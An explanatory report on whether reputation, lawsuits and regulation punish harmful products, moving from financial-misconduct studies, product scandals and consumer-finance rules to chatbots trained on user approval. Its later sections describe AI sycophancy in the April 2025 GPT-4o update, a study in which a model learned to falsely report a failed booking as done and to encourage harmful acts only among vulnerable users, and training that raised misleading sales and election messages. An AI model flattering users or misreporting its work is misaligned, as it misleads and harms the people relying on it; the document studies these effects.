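As in the toy maker's case, the estimate of lost reputation is what remains after subtracting the measured costs, so it includes any cost the researchers failed to measure. A third of the firms went bankrupt, and the news may have revealed business problems unrelated to trust.

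The sample also contains only firms that regulators caught. Karpoff and colleagues divided the number of enforcement actions by the number of firms that restated their accounts and got about 40%. They regard this as a very rough guide to the chance of being caught, since firms also restate their accounts for innocent reasons and some frauds go undetected.

False financial accounts are also unusually easy for the market to punish. The victims were investors, who set the share price and could sell within minutes of hearing the news.

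### When the harm falls on other people

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) separated wrongs against a firm's own customers and investors from wrongs against third parties. They studied 40 penalties that British financial authorities imposed on listed companies between 2001 and January 2011. Regulators then generally said nothing until an investigation ended, when they announced the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits over such offences were rare in Britain, so the researchers did not have to guess what court awards investors expected.

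| Who was harmed | Cases | Abnormal return over three days | Lost reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 2.31% of market value |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) | None detectable |
| All cases | 40 | −1.68% | 1.41% of market value |

Wrongs against customers included mis-selling and misleading advertisements. Wrongs against third parties included weak checks on money laundering and trades meant to manipulate other companies' share prices. Investors did not punish firms for wrongs against third parties, although the average fine for these was higher as a share of the firm's value.

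Across all cases, Armour and colleagues estimate that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, or a little over five times the fines and compensation combined. The sample is small, and the first group combines cheated customers with investors who received important news late, so the 2.31% may not apply to mis-selling alone. Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a larger study of American corporate lawsuits. Armour and colleagues think this may be because that study included less serious cases.

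Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, similarly found that polluting firms lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was attributable to reputational damage. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this finding and got the same result with newer data.

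Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified almost 22,000 press releases for *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*. They found that firms took more steps to build their reputation after serious environmental or social violations, but that these steps typically did not benefit the people harmed.

Armour and his co-authors concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because reputation does not deter such harm. The same reasoning applies to step 3 of the precedent argument. If an AI system mainly harms people who did not buy it, these studies give little reason to expect its seller to lose customers.

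### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Somebody had put cyanide in the capsules after they left the factory. The company recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost roughly $100 million, and Tylenol's share of the market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 37% to 7%.

Customers were able to punish Johnson & Johnson because they could buy aspirin from the same shelf instead of Tylenol. Mitchell estimated that damage to the company's brands cost shareholders $1.24 billion, about twelve times the cost of the recall. Johnson & Johnson then brought Tylenol back in packaging that made tampering visible, and within about a year the brand had regained most of its market share.

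Customers left even though the company had not caused the poisoning, so the case shows that customers avoid an obvious danger, but not that they punish wrongdoing. The quick recovery suggests investors may have overestimated the lasting damage.

### ValuJet

On 11 May 1996 a plane flown by the fast-growing American budget airline ValuJet crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe, and they started a fire. Investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet for supervising it poorly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator.

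The FAA grounded ValuJet in June and let it fly again at the end of September. The airline made a profit of $67.8 million in 1995 and lost $41.5 million in 1996. The grounding could explain that loss, but the airline lost even more in 1997, when it could fly all year. It then merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name, presumably because passengers still associated the name ValuJet with the crash.

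Passengers had been less cautious before the crash. ValuJet's cheap fares kept attracting customers even after several accidents, including a 1995 engine fire that destroyed a plane on the runway.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Sales of Vioxx stayed at around $2.5 billion a year.

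Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events a year per 100 patients taking the drug, compared with 0.78 per 100 taking a placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra case every 17 months, and could not have told which cases the drug had caused. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

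Most of Merck's punishment came from investors. Customers had hardly reacted to the earlier trial, and the regulator had strengthened the warnings on Vioxx but left it on the market. On the day Merck withdrew the drug, its shares fell by 27%, losing about $27 billion in market value. Some of the fall reflected lost income from Vioxx, and much of the rest reflected fear of lawsuits. In 2007 Merck agreed to settle most of the claims for $4.85 billion, far less than many investors had feared.

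### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville was the largest American producer of asbestos, a fireproof mineral used in insulation. Inhaled asbestos fibres can cause cancer, usually 20 to 50 years later. In letters from 1935, one of the company's lawyers agreed with another manufacturer that the less people said about asbestos, the better. A major study of insulation workers established the danger in 1964, but American use of asbestos kept rising until 1973.

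Asbestos mostly harmed the people who worked with it, while its buyers were builders, shipyards and factories, which therefore had little reason to stop buying it. The punishment came from lawsuits instead. In August 1982, Johns-Manville's parent company faced about 16,500 lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy to deal with them, although it still had a net worth of about $1.1 billion. Most of its shares later went to a trust for the victims, which for many years could pay only a small fraction of each claim.

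The company expected future lawsuits to cost about $2 billion. An executive thirty years earlier would have valued that cost at about $85 million, using the yearly discount factor of 0.9 applied to other delayed penalties. Bankruptcy was a severe punishment, but it came too late to influence most of the decisions that caused the harm.

### When markets punish a product

The table sets these four cases beside the four products from earlier sections.

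| Product | Delay before harm | Tracing harm to the product | Who bore it | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | Hours or less | Easy | Customers | Other painkillers | Customers left at once; most returned within a year |
| ValuJet | None | Easy | Passengers and crew | Other airlines | Regulator grounded it; losses continued; it changed its name |
| Vioxx | Months or years | Only through large trials | Patients | Other painkillers | Sold for five years; investors reacted when Merck withdrew it |
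| Asbestos | Decades | Only through studies of many workers | Mostly workers | Other insulation, often worse | Sold for decades; lawsuits bankrupted the producer |
| Cigarettes | Decades | Only through large studies | Smokers and people near them | Poor for an addicted smoker | Still profitable |
| Payment protection insurance | Until a claim, if any | Hard without a rejected claim | Borrowers | Separate insurance, which few considered | Profitable until regulators intervened |
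| Gambling machines | Minutes for losses, longer for debts | Easy | Mainly a minority of players | Other pastimes | Still profitable |
| Social media | Weeks to years | Hard for one user | Some users, and people left out | Few that friends also use | Still profitable |

Customers seem to punish a product when it harms them quickly, they can tell that it did, and they can easily buy something else. Tylenol and ValuJet meet all three conditions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update within days of releasing it. The update flattered its users, a fault that people could also notice at once. Most of the other products in the table fail at least one condition, usually because the harm comes late.

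Gambling machines are the clearest exception. Players lose money quickly and could easily go to the cinema instead, but many of those who lose the most lack the self-control to stay away.

Vioxx and asbestos are a different kind of exception, because their makers paid heavily even though customers could not trace the harm themselves. Most asbestos victims were not even customers. Researchers found the harm and courts could make the firms pay, which gave investors a reason to react. Without large studies or the right to sue, both products might have stayed on the market longer.

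The eight famous cases in the table cannot show which condition matters most, because quick harm is usually also easy to trace. They also cannot show how often markets punish harmful products, because famous cases are not a random sample. Bromiley and Marcus used a fairer sample, which included every major car recall that came without earlier warning during the years they chose. Markets punished those carmakers much less than the companies in the famous cases, but even this sample leaves out defective cars that nobody recalled.

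## What duties of care changed

Falling share prices and lawsuits punish a firm after it has sold a harmful product. Legislators can also set rules in advance for how firms treat their customers, and they have mostly used four kinds.

A *disclosure rule* requires a firm to tell customers something but leaves the choice to them. Since 2010, American credit card statements have had to show how long it will take to pay off a debt with only the minimum payments. A *ban* forbids a specific practice. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009, which required this disclosure, also banned double-cycle billing, in which banks charged interest on the average of two months' balances. A customer who cut her balance from $1,000 one month to $100 the next would have paid interest on $550.

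A *duty of care* obliges a firm to avoid foreseeable harm to its users. It doesn't list forbidden practices, so it can cover ones that nobody has invented yet. The UK's Consumer Duty for financial firms is an example. A *fiduciary duty* is stricter, because it requires a firm or person to put the client's interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she also profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds.

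### Fee limits and disclosure on credit cards

The CARD Act contained both a disclosure rule and limits on fees, so researchers could compare the two. Banks had been letting customers spend beyond their credit limits and then charging them a fee. From February 2010, a bank could charge this fee only if the customer had agreed to it in advance, and only once per billing cycle. Limits on late fees followed in August.

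In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared how fees changed on consumer cards, which the CARD Act covered, and on small-business cards, which it did not. Most banks issued both through the same units on similar terms. If fees fell by 3 percentage points on consumer cards and by 1 point on business cards, the estimated effect of the Act would be a 2-point reduction. This method assumes that fees on the two would otherwise have moved together, as they had before the Act.

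| Customers | Fall in yearly fees, in percentage points of the average balance | Saving per account per year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score below 660 | 5.3 | $57.69 |
| Credit score above 660 | 0.5 | $7.59 |
| All | 1.6 | $22.58 |

Across all American credit card debt, the saving came to an estimated $11.9 billion a year.

The disclosure rule, which required statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months, achieved far less than the fee limits. The share of customers paying at that rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about one two-hundredth of the saving from the fee limits. A more prominent disclosure might have had more effect, since many banks showed the figure only on the full monthly statement, which online customers had to open as a separate file.

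### Whether the costs came back

Critics of the Act predicted that banks would recover the lost fees by raising interest rates. The same would happen in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, where hotels only break even, so a cap on parking charges pushes up the room rate.

Agarwal and colleagues found no such rise in interest charges. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees this way, and they could rule out a recovery of more than 61% with 95% confidence. Even at 61%, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year. Credit limits and balances did not shrink either, though the estimate for new accounts was too imprecise to be useful.

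A model by Heidhues and colleagues suggests why. In it, a payment card issuer collects hidden charges of 80 a year from each customer and spends 60 running the card. It keeps the remaining 20 because the annual fee cannot fall below zero. If a law cuts the charges to 70, the issuer still makes 10 per customer. Any issuer that introduced an annual fee would lose customers to rivals who could still profit without one, so the cut comes out of profits. Fees would have to rise only if the law cut the charges below 60. Banks did expect lower profits. JPMorgan's chief executive put the cost at up to $750 million a year, and Bank of America at $800 million, although banks had a reason to exaggerate.

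The records end less than three years after the fee limits began, so they cannot show whether banks recovered the money later. Other limits did raise some prices. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study which found that banks made up about 30% of the revenue they lost to a cap on the fees they collect when customers pay by debit card.

Another part of the CARD Act restricted banks' ability to raise a customer's interest rate after learning more about her. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, found that this made customers' rates more alike. Prices fell on average and for high-risk borrowers, but rose for some others. In the subprime market, which serves people with low credit scores, more than 30% of the safest borrowers now faced prices above what they were willing to pay.

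### Advisers who must act for the client

A variable annuity is a retirement product in which an insurer invests the customer's money in funds and can later pay it out as income. American insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

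In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. Brokers and insurers had evidently started to adjust early, but the rule never came fully into force because a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. The rule applied nationally, so there were no unaffected states for comparison.

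American states differ in whether their courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used this difference to compare annuity sales in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Over ten years, a $100,000 investment would earn about $3,600 more at 4.25% a year than at 4%.

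A duty could improve advice by making bad advice more expensive, since a badly advised client can sue. It could also raise the cost of staying in business, for example through extra compliance staff, which would drive some firms out and might leave customers with less choice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved advice, though this result comes from their economic model and not from a state that had tried it.

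The Department of Labor issued another fiduciary rule in 2024, which would have covered one-off advice to move savings out of an employer's pension plan. A federal judge in Texas set it aside in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reported that the department would return to a test from 1975 and did not plan a replacement. Brokers must still meet other federal and state standards for acting in a client's best interest.

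### The UK Consumer Duty

The FCA, which oversaw most of the refunds for payment protection insurance, introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023 for products still on sale and extended it to older ones a year later. Its main principle is that "a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three cross-cutting rules, which the Personal Finance Society's *A practical guide to Consumer Duty in Personal Finance* (2022) sets out, require a firm to:

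- act in good faith towards customers;
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm;
- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

More detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

The most important change is that firms themselves must now assess their customers' outcomes and be able to prove them (Clifford Chance, 2022). Their boards must review the results every year. A lender selling payment protection insurance would now have to show the FCA why the policy was fair value, instead of waiting for regulators to collect evidence that it was not.

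The Duty has limits. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaking it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, so enforcement depends largely on the FCA. Firms don't have to match competitors' prices or keep prices low. They also don't have to protect customers from risks inherent in a product, such as investment losses, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Why a new Consumer Duty?* points out.

The closest parallel to payment protection insurance is guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance. If a car is stolen or destroyed in a crash, GAP insurance covers the difference between the regular car insurer's payment and what the driver paid or still owes. The FCA reported in early 2024 that GAP insurers were paying out only 6% of premiums in claims, while some paid up to 70% of premiums in commission. Several insurers agreed to stop selling it until they had improved its value. The FCA later counted changes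 to GAP commissions among the Duty's first successes, along with higher savings rates and simpler charges for financial advice, according to Forvis Mazars' *Observations from the FCA's Consumer Duty webinar*. But the FCA intervened directly in the GAP market, so this case cannot show what firms would have done under the Duty alone.

The other evidence is weaker. Banks passed on rises in the Bank of England's base rate to savers more quickly, but competition or public criticism could have caused this. The cost of borrowing to pay insurance premiums monthly has also fallen, but the FCA measured that fall from 2022, before the Duty existed. The Duty applied to nearly all consumer finance firms at once, so there is no comparison group like the small-business cards.

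Firms also struggle to produce the evidence the Duty depends on. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of 56 firms' monitoring. CMS's *FCA Review* reports that some relied too heavily on complaints, and some could not show whether their changes had improved outcomes for customers. Others tracked figures, such as conversion rates, that had little connection to how customers fared. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FCA was investigating six possible breaches, mostly over fair value.

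### Online services

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk that users will see illegal content or that children will see harmful content, and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The main duties took effect during 2025. Ofcom's early fines were small and against minor companies. They included £20,000 for the message board 4chan, which had ignored requests for information, and £1 million for a pornography company without proper age checks. The Act mostly concerns what people see, so it does little for adults who lose sleep watching harmless videos.

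The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and to reduce the ones they find. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

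In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the Act, through endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised feed. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok disputed the finding. This second case is a much harder test of the law because the personalised feed is central to TikTok's business, whereas the points for watching in the first case were an optional extra that the company could easily drop.

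Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. A ban for a whole age group could help children who stay on social media because their friends do, since their friends would have to leave too. The country's online safety regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure does not measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have several accounts and can open another with a false age. The Australian government has also promised a broader "digital duty of care".

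These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have improved users' lives. Counts of fines and deleted accounts measure only what regulators and platforms have done.

### Duties for AI companies

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly sets specific requirements. The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, a right British customers do not have under the Consumer Duty.

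An earlier draft would also have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed that provision. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

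Lange, a philosopher, argues for a much broader obligation on developers whose assistants people use over long periods. Such assistants express concern for the user and invite her to rely on them, while the developer can change them whenever it likes. In his view this makes the developer a fiduciary with four duties:

| Duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep its interest in engagement from overriding the user's interests |
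| Care | Look for harms that users cannot detect themselves, and act on them |
| Candour | Tell users about important changes in advance, and not let the assistant promise more than the developer will sustain |
| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users signed up for |

Under the duty of loyalty, a developer must remove a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from influencing decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. Lange thinks AI assistants are a harder case than financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, but a developer may train the assistant on the same measure of engagement that earns it money.

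Lange considers it a breach of the duty of good faith for a developer to make its assistant disagree with users more often if they did not authorise the change. This applies even if the developer announces the change, expects to lose money by it, and correctly believes it is good for users. Developers may therefore find it hard to know when they are allowed to serve a user's long-run interest against her present wishes. Lange offers his account as an ethical argument to complement regulation.

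### Users and shareholders

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to make digital platforms fiduciaries for their users. Directors of American companies already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. If a platform earns more when people scroll longer, its directors cannot put both users and shareholders first. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would make stronger measures, such as changes to the platforms' business model, seem unnecessary.

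The usual reply is that a director's duty to shareholders never includes breaking the law. JPMorgan's directors had no duty to keep charging fees that the CARD Act prohibited, even though stopping would cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars. If a law puts users' interests ahead of profit, shareholders are entitled only to what the company can earn while complying.

This reply works better for fee limits than for a general duty of loyalty. Whether a bank charged a fee is a matter of fact, but whether a longer conversation with a chatbot serves the user is a matter of judgement. The company's staff would make thousands of such judgements out of public view, and could favour shareholders in every close case without clearly breaking the law. Lange's independent reviews and records of decisions would make this easier to detect, but a regulator or court would still have to act on the findings.

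### Faults the firm cannot see

The Consumer Duty covers only foreseeable harm, which might seem to reward firms for not looking for harm. Lange's duty of care closes this gap by requiring developers to detect the harm they can. Someone who becomes delusional over months of conversations with a chatbot may notice nothing unusual in any one of them, but the developer can search for the pattern across many users. In Lange's view, a developer breaks its duty if it could detect such a pattern but does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

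If a developer claims that monitoring would be too expensive, Lange wants independent reviewers to check its figures. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to observe them more closely. He therefore accepts that a developer may build a system that prevents monitoring in order to protect privacy, but not in order to avoid learning about harm.

A developer does not breach a duty of care by failing to find a fault that no available test could have revealed. Under *strict liability*, a firm must pay for harm even if it was not careless, but there is often an exception for undetectable defects. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, exempt a manufacturer from liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this exemption in some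 circumstances.

Without the exception, a developer would have a reason to be cautious about faults it cannot identify, but only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, which makes it worth $100 million to society. A company with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $20 million on average. The company therefore has no financial reason to pay for the precaution.

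Regulators can also require precautions that do not depend on knowing what the fault is, such as releasing a system to a few users first, watching what happens and keeping the ability to withdraw it. These precautions work only if the harm appears, and somebody recognises it, while withdrawing the system can still stop it.

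## Chatbots trained on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it, before releasing it to everyone. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the new version because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them.

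Sycophancy is a useful test of the precedent argument, because users may enjoy flattery at the time and be harmed by it later. If AI follows the pattern of the older products, companies whose chatbots flatter users should have gained users or money from it, at least for a while.

### How ratings produce flattery

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. To make it more helpful, developers ask people to compare pairs of its answers and train a second model to predict which one a person will prefer. The second model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores s_A and answer B scores s_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

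1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

e^(0.2/β),

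where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 55, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 98% of the time. The raters had only a slight preference for agreement, and nobody asked for a flatterer.

Real training is messier, because raters also reward accuracy. Models may also pick up some sycophancy from the human writing they are first trained on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says it is still somewhat unclear how much comes from that writing and how much from training on approval.

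Sycophancy falls between designed exploitation and goal misalignment. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to flatter people, and its published guidelines discouraged flattery. But the company chose to train on users' approval, which is also good for business, and it was able to remove the worst of the flattery by restoring an older version. For a similar reason, ranking social media posts by engagement can promote arguments.

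### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

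Suppose a candid answer gets 1 point more than a flattering one on the main score, but 2 points less on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in the trial with users, but none of the automated tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers at the company thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

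OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users shared examples of absurd praise online. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

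The episode supports the precedent argument up to the day of release, because users' ratings and the trial both favoured the worse model and OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts. The withdrawal counts against the argument, because OpenAI pulled the model within days even though it had tested well and no court or regulator had ordered its removal. OpenAI gives no figures for cancelled subscriptions or lost users, so it is unclear whether customers had begun to leave or the company mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. The company promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked the model in trials.

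### Whether people prefer flattery

Milder flattery was common in models that stayed on the market. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer of every selected post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Reddit users can misjudge a quarrel, and newer models may behave differently because the tests ended in August 2025.

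Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering version, which was told to treat the person's actions as justified, or to a version told to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

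In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply, either flattering or critical. The flattering reply had larger effects here, raising people's belief that they were in the right by 43% in one experiment and 62% in the other. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that a human, rather than an AI, had written the reply did not significantly change its influence on these judgements.

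Users may find this kind of flattery harder to notice than the flattery in the April update. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the critical model. Tylenol's customers left because they knew about the danger, but a user who thinks she has received impartial advice has no such reason to switch.

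The experiments are weaker evidence that flattery is profitable. They compared a flattering model with one that disapproved of the user, so people may have preferred the flattering one only because it did not scold them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. After one conversation, they also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

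### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. They took a small Meta model that already had safety training and rewarded it for positive feedback from other language models simulating users. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

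In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encourage only them, and give the others appropriate advice.

Suppose a chatbot learns behavior that raises approval among 2% of its users from 10% to 90% and leaves approval among the rest unchanged. Average approval rises by only 1.6 percentage points, so a company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement. Casinos get a large share of their income from heavy gamblers, but training on approval can produce a model that harms a few users even if the company earns almost nothing from them.

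Precautions helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training.

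No real person took part in this research. The descriptions of the vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible, although the results held without those hints. Williams and colleagues also say that the setup of another experiment, on advice about risky choices, was unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real users reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but the experiments cannot show how many such users a real chatbot has, or how long those users would keep approving of it.

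### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They trained two small models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then reinforced the more popular message. The table shows results for the training method that generally won more votes, which also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

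| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

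False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract overstates the sales result. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. El and Zou ran their check for misleading claims three times, and the whole difference came from one run. The large increase for Qwen on social media is better supported, because it appeared in all three runs.

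The extra false claims also cannot explain most of the models' success. Llama's share of wins rose by 5.9 percentage points, and the additional misleading pitches would account for only about 0.3 of those points even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win. Something else, perhaps livelier writing, must have produced the rest, so a company might be able to keep most of the gain without the false claims. However, the check may have missed vaguer exaggeration, such as a reference to "high-quality materials", which could also have helped.

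Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing people with short biographies. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in election messages did not, on average.

El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated figure, so the simulation seems to predict first impressions of a sales pitch fairly well. But nobody bought anything, and reputation in Klein and Leffler's model depends on what happens after the first purchase. In one example, a model described a watch case as silicone, though the original description did not mention the material. A real buyer might discover that the case was plastic, return it and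 warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o itself lasted much longer than the April update. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It removed the model again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because free users could not choose it.

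OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six more months after customers demanded it, which suggests that their attachment had some commercial value. But people had reasons besides flattery to like GPT-4o, such as its warmth or writing style, so the protests don't show that they wanted to be flattered. OpenAI also eventually removed the model, against the wishes of its most devoted users.

Some users disliked the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People described testing the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, or asking a rival chatbot the same question. Many then told ChatGPT to be more critical. Others skipped the compliments or switched to a competitor, and some stopped using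 AI for emotional support.

Others valued the agreement, including people who were isolated or recovering from trauma. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. These are rough estimates from counting words associated with each theme. The study does not count how many people switched or stopped, and people who had given up ChatGPT were probably less likely to post on the forum. The study shows that some customers switch or stop once they notice flattery, but not whether enough do so to affect a company's income.

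### Loneliness and the lawsuits

Flattery might also keep people talking to a chatbot at the expense of their friendships. In March 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

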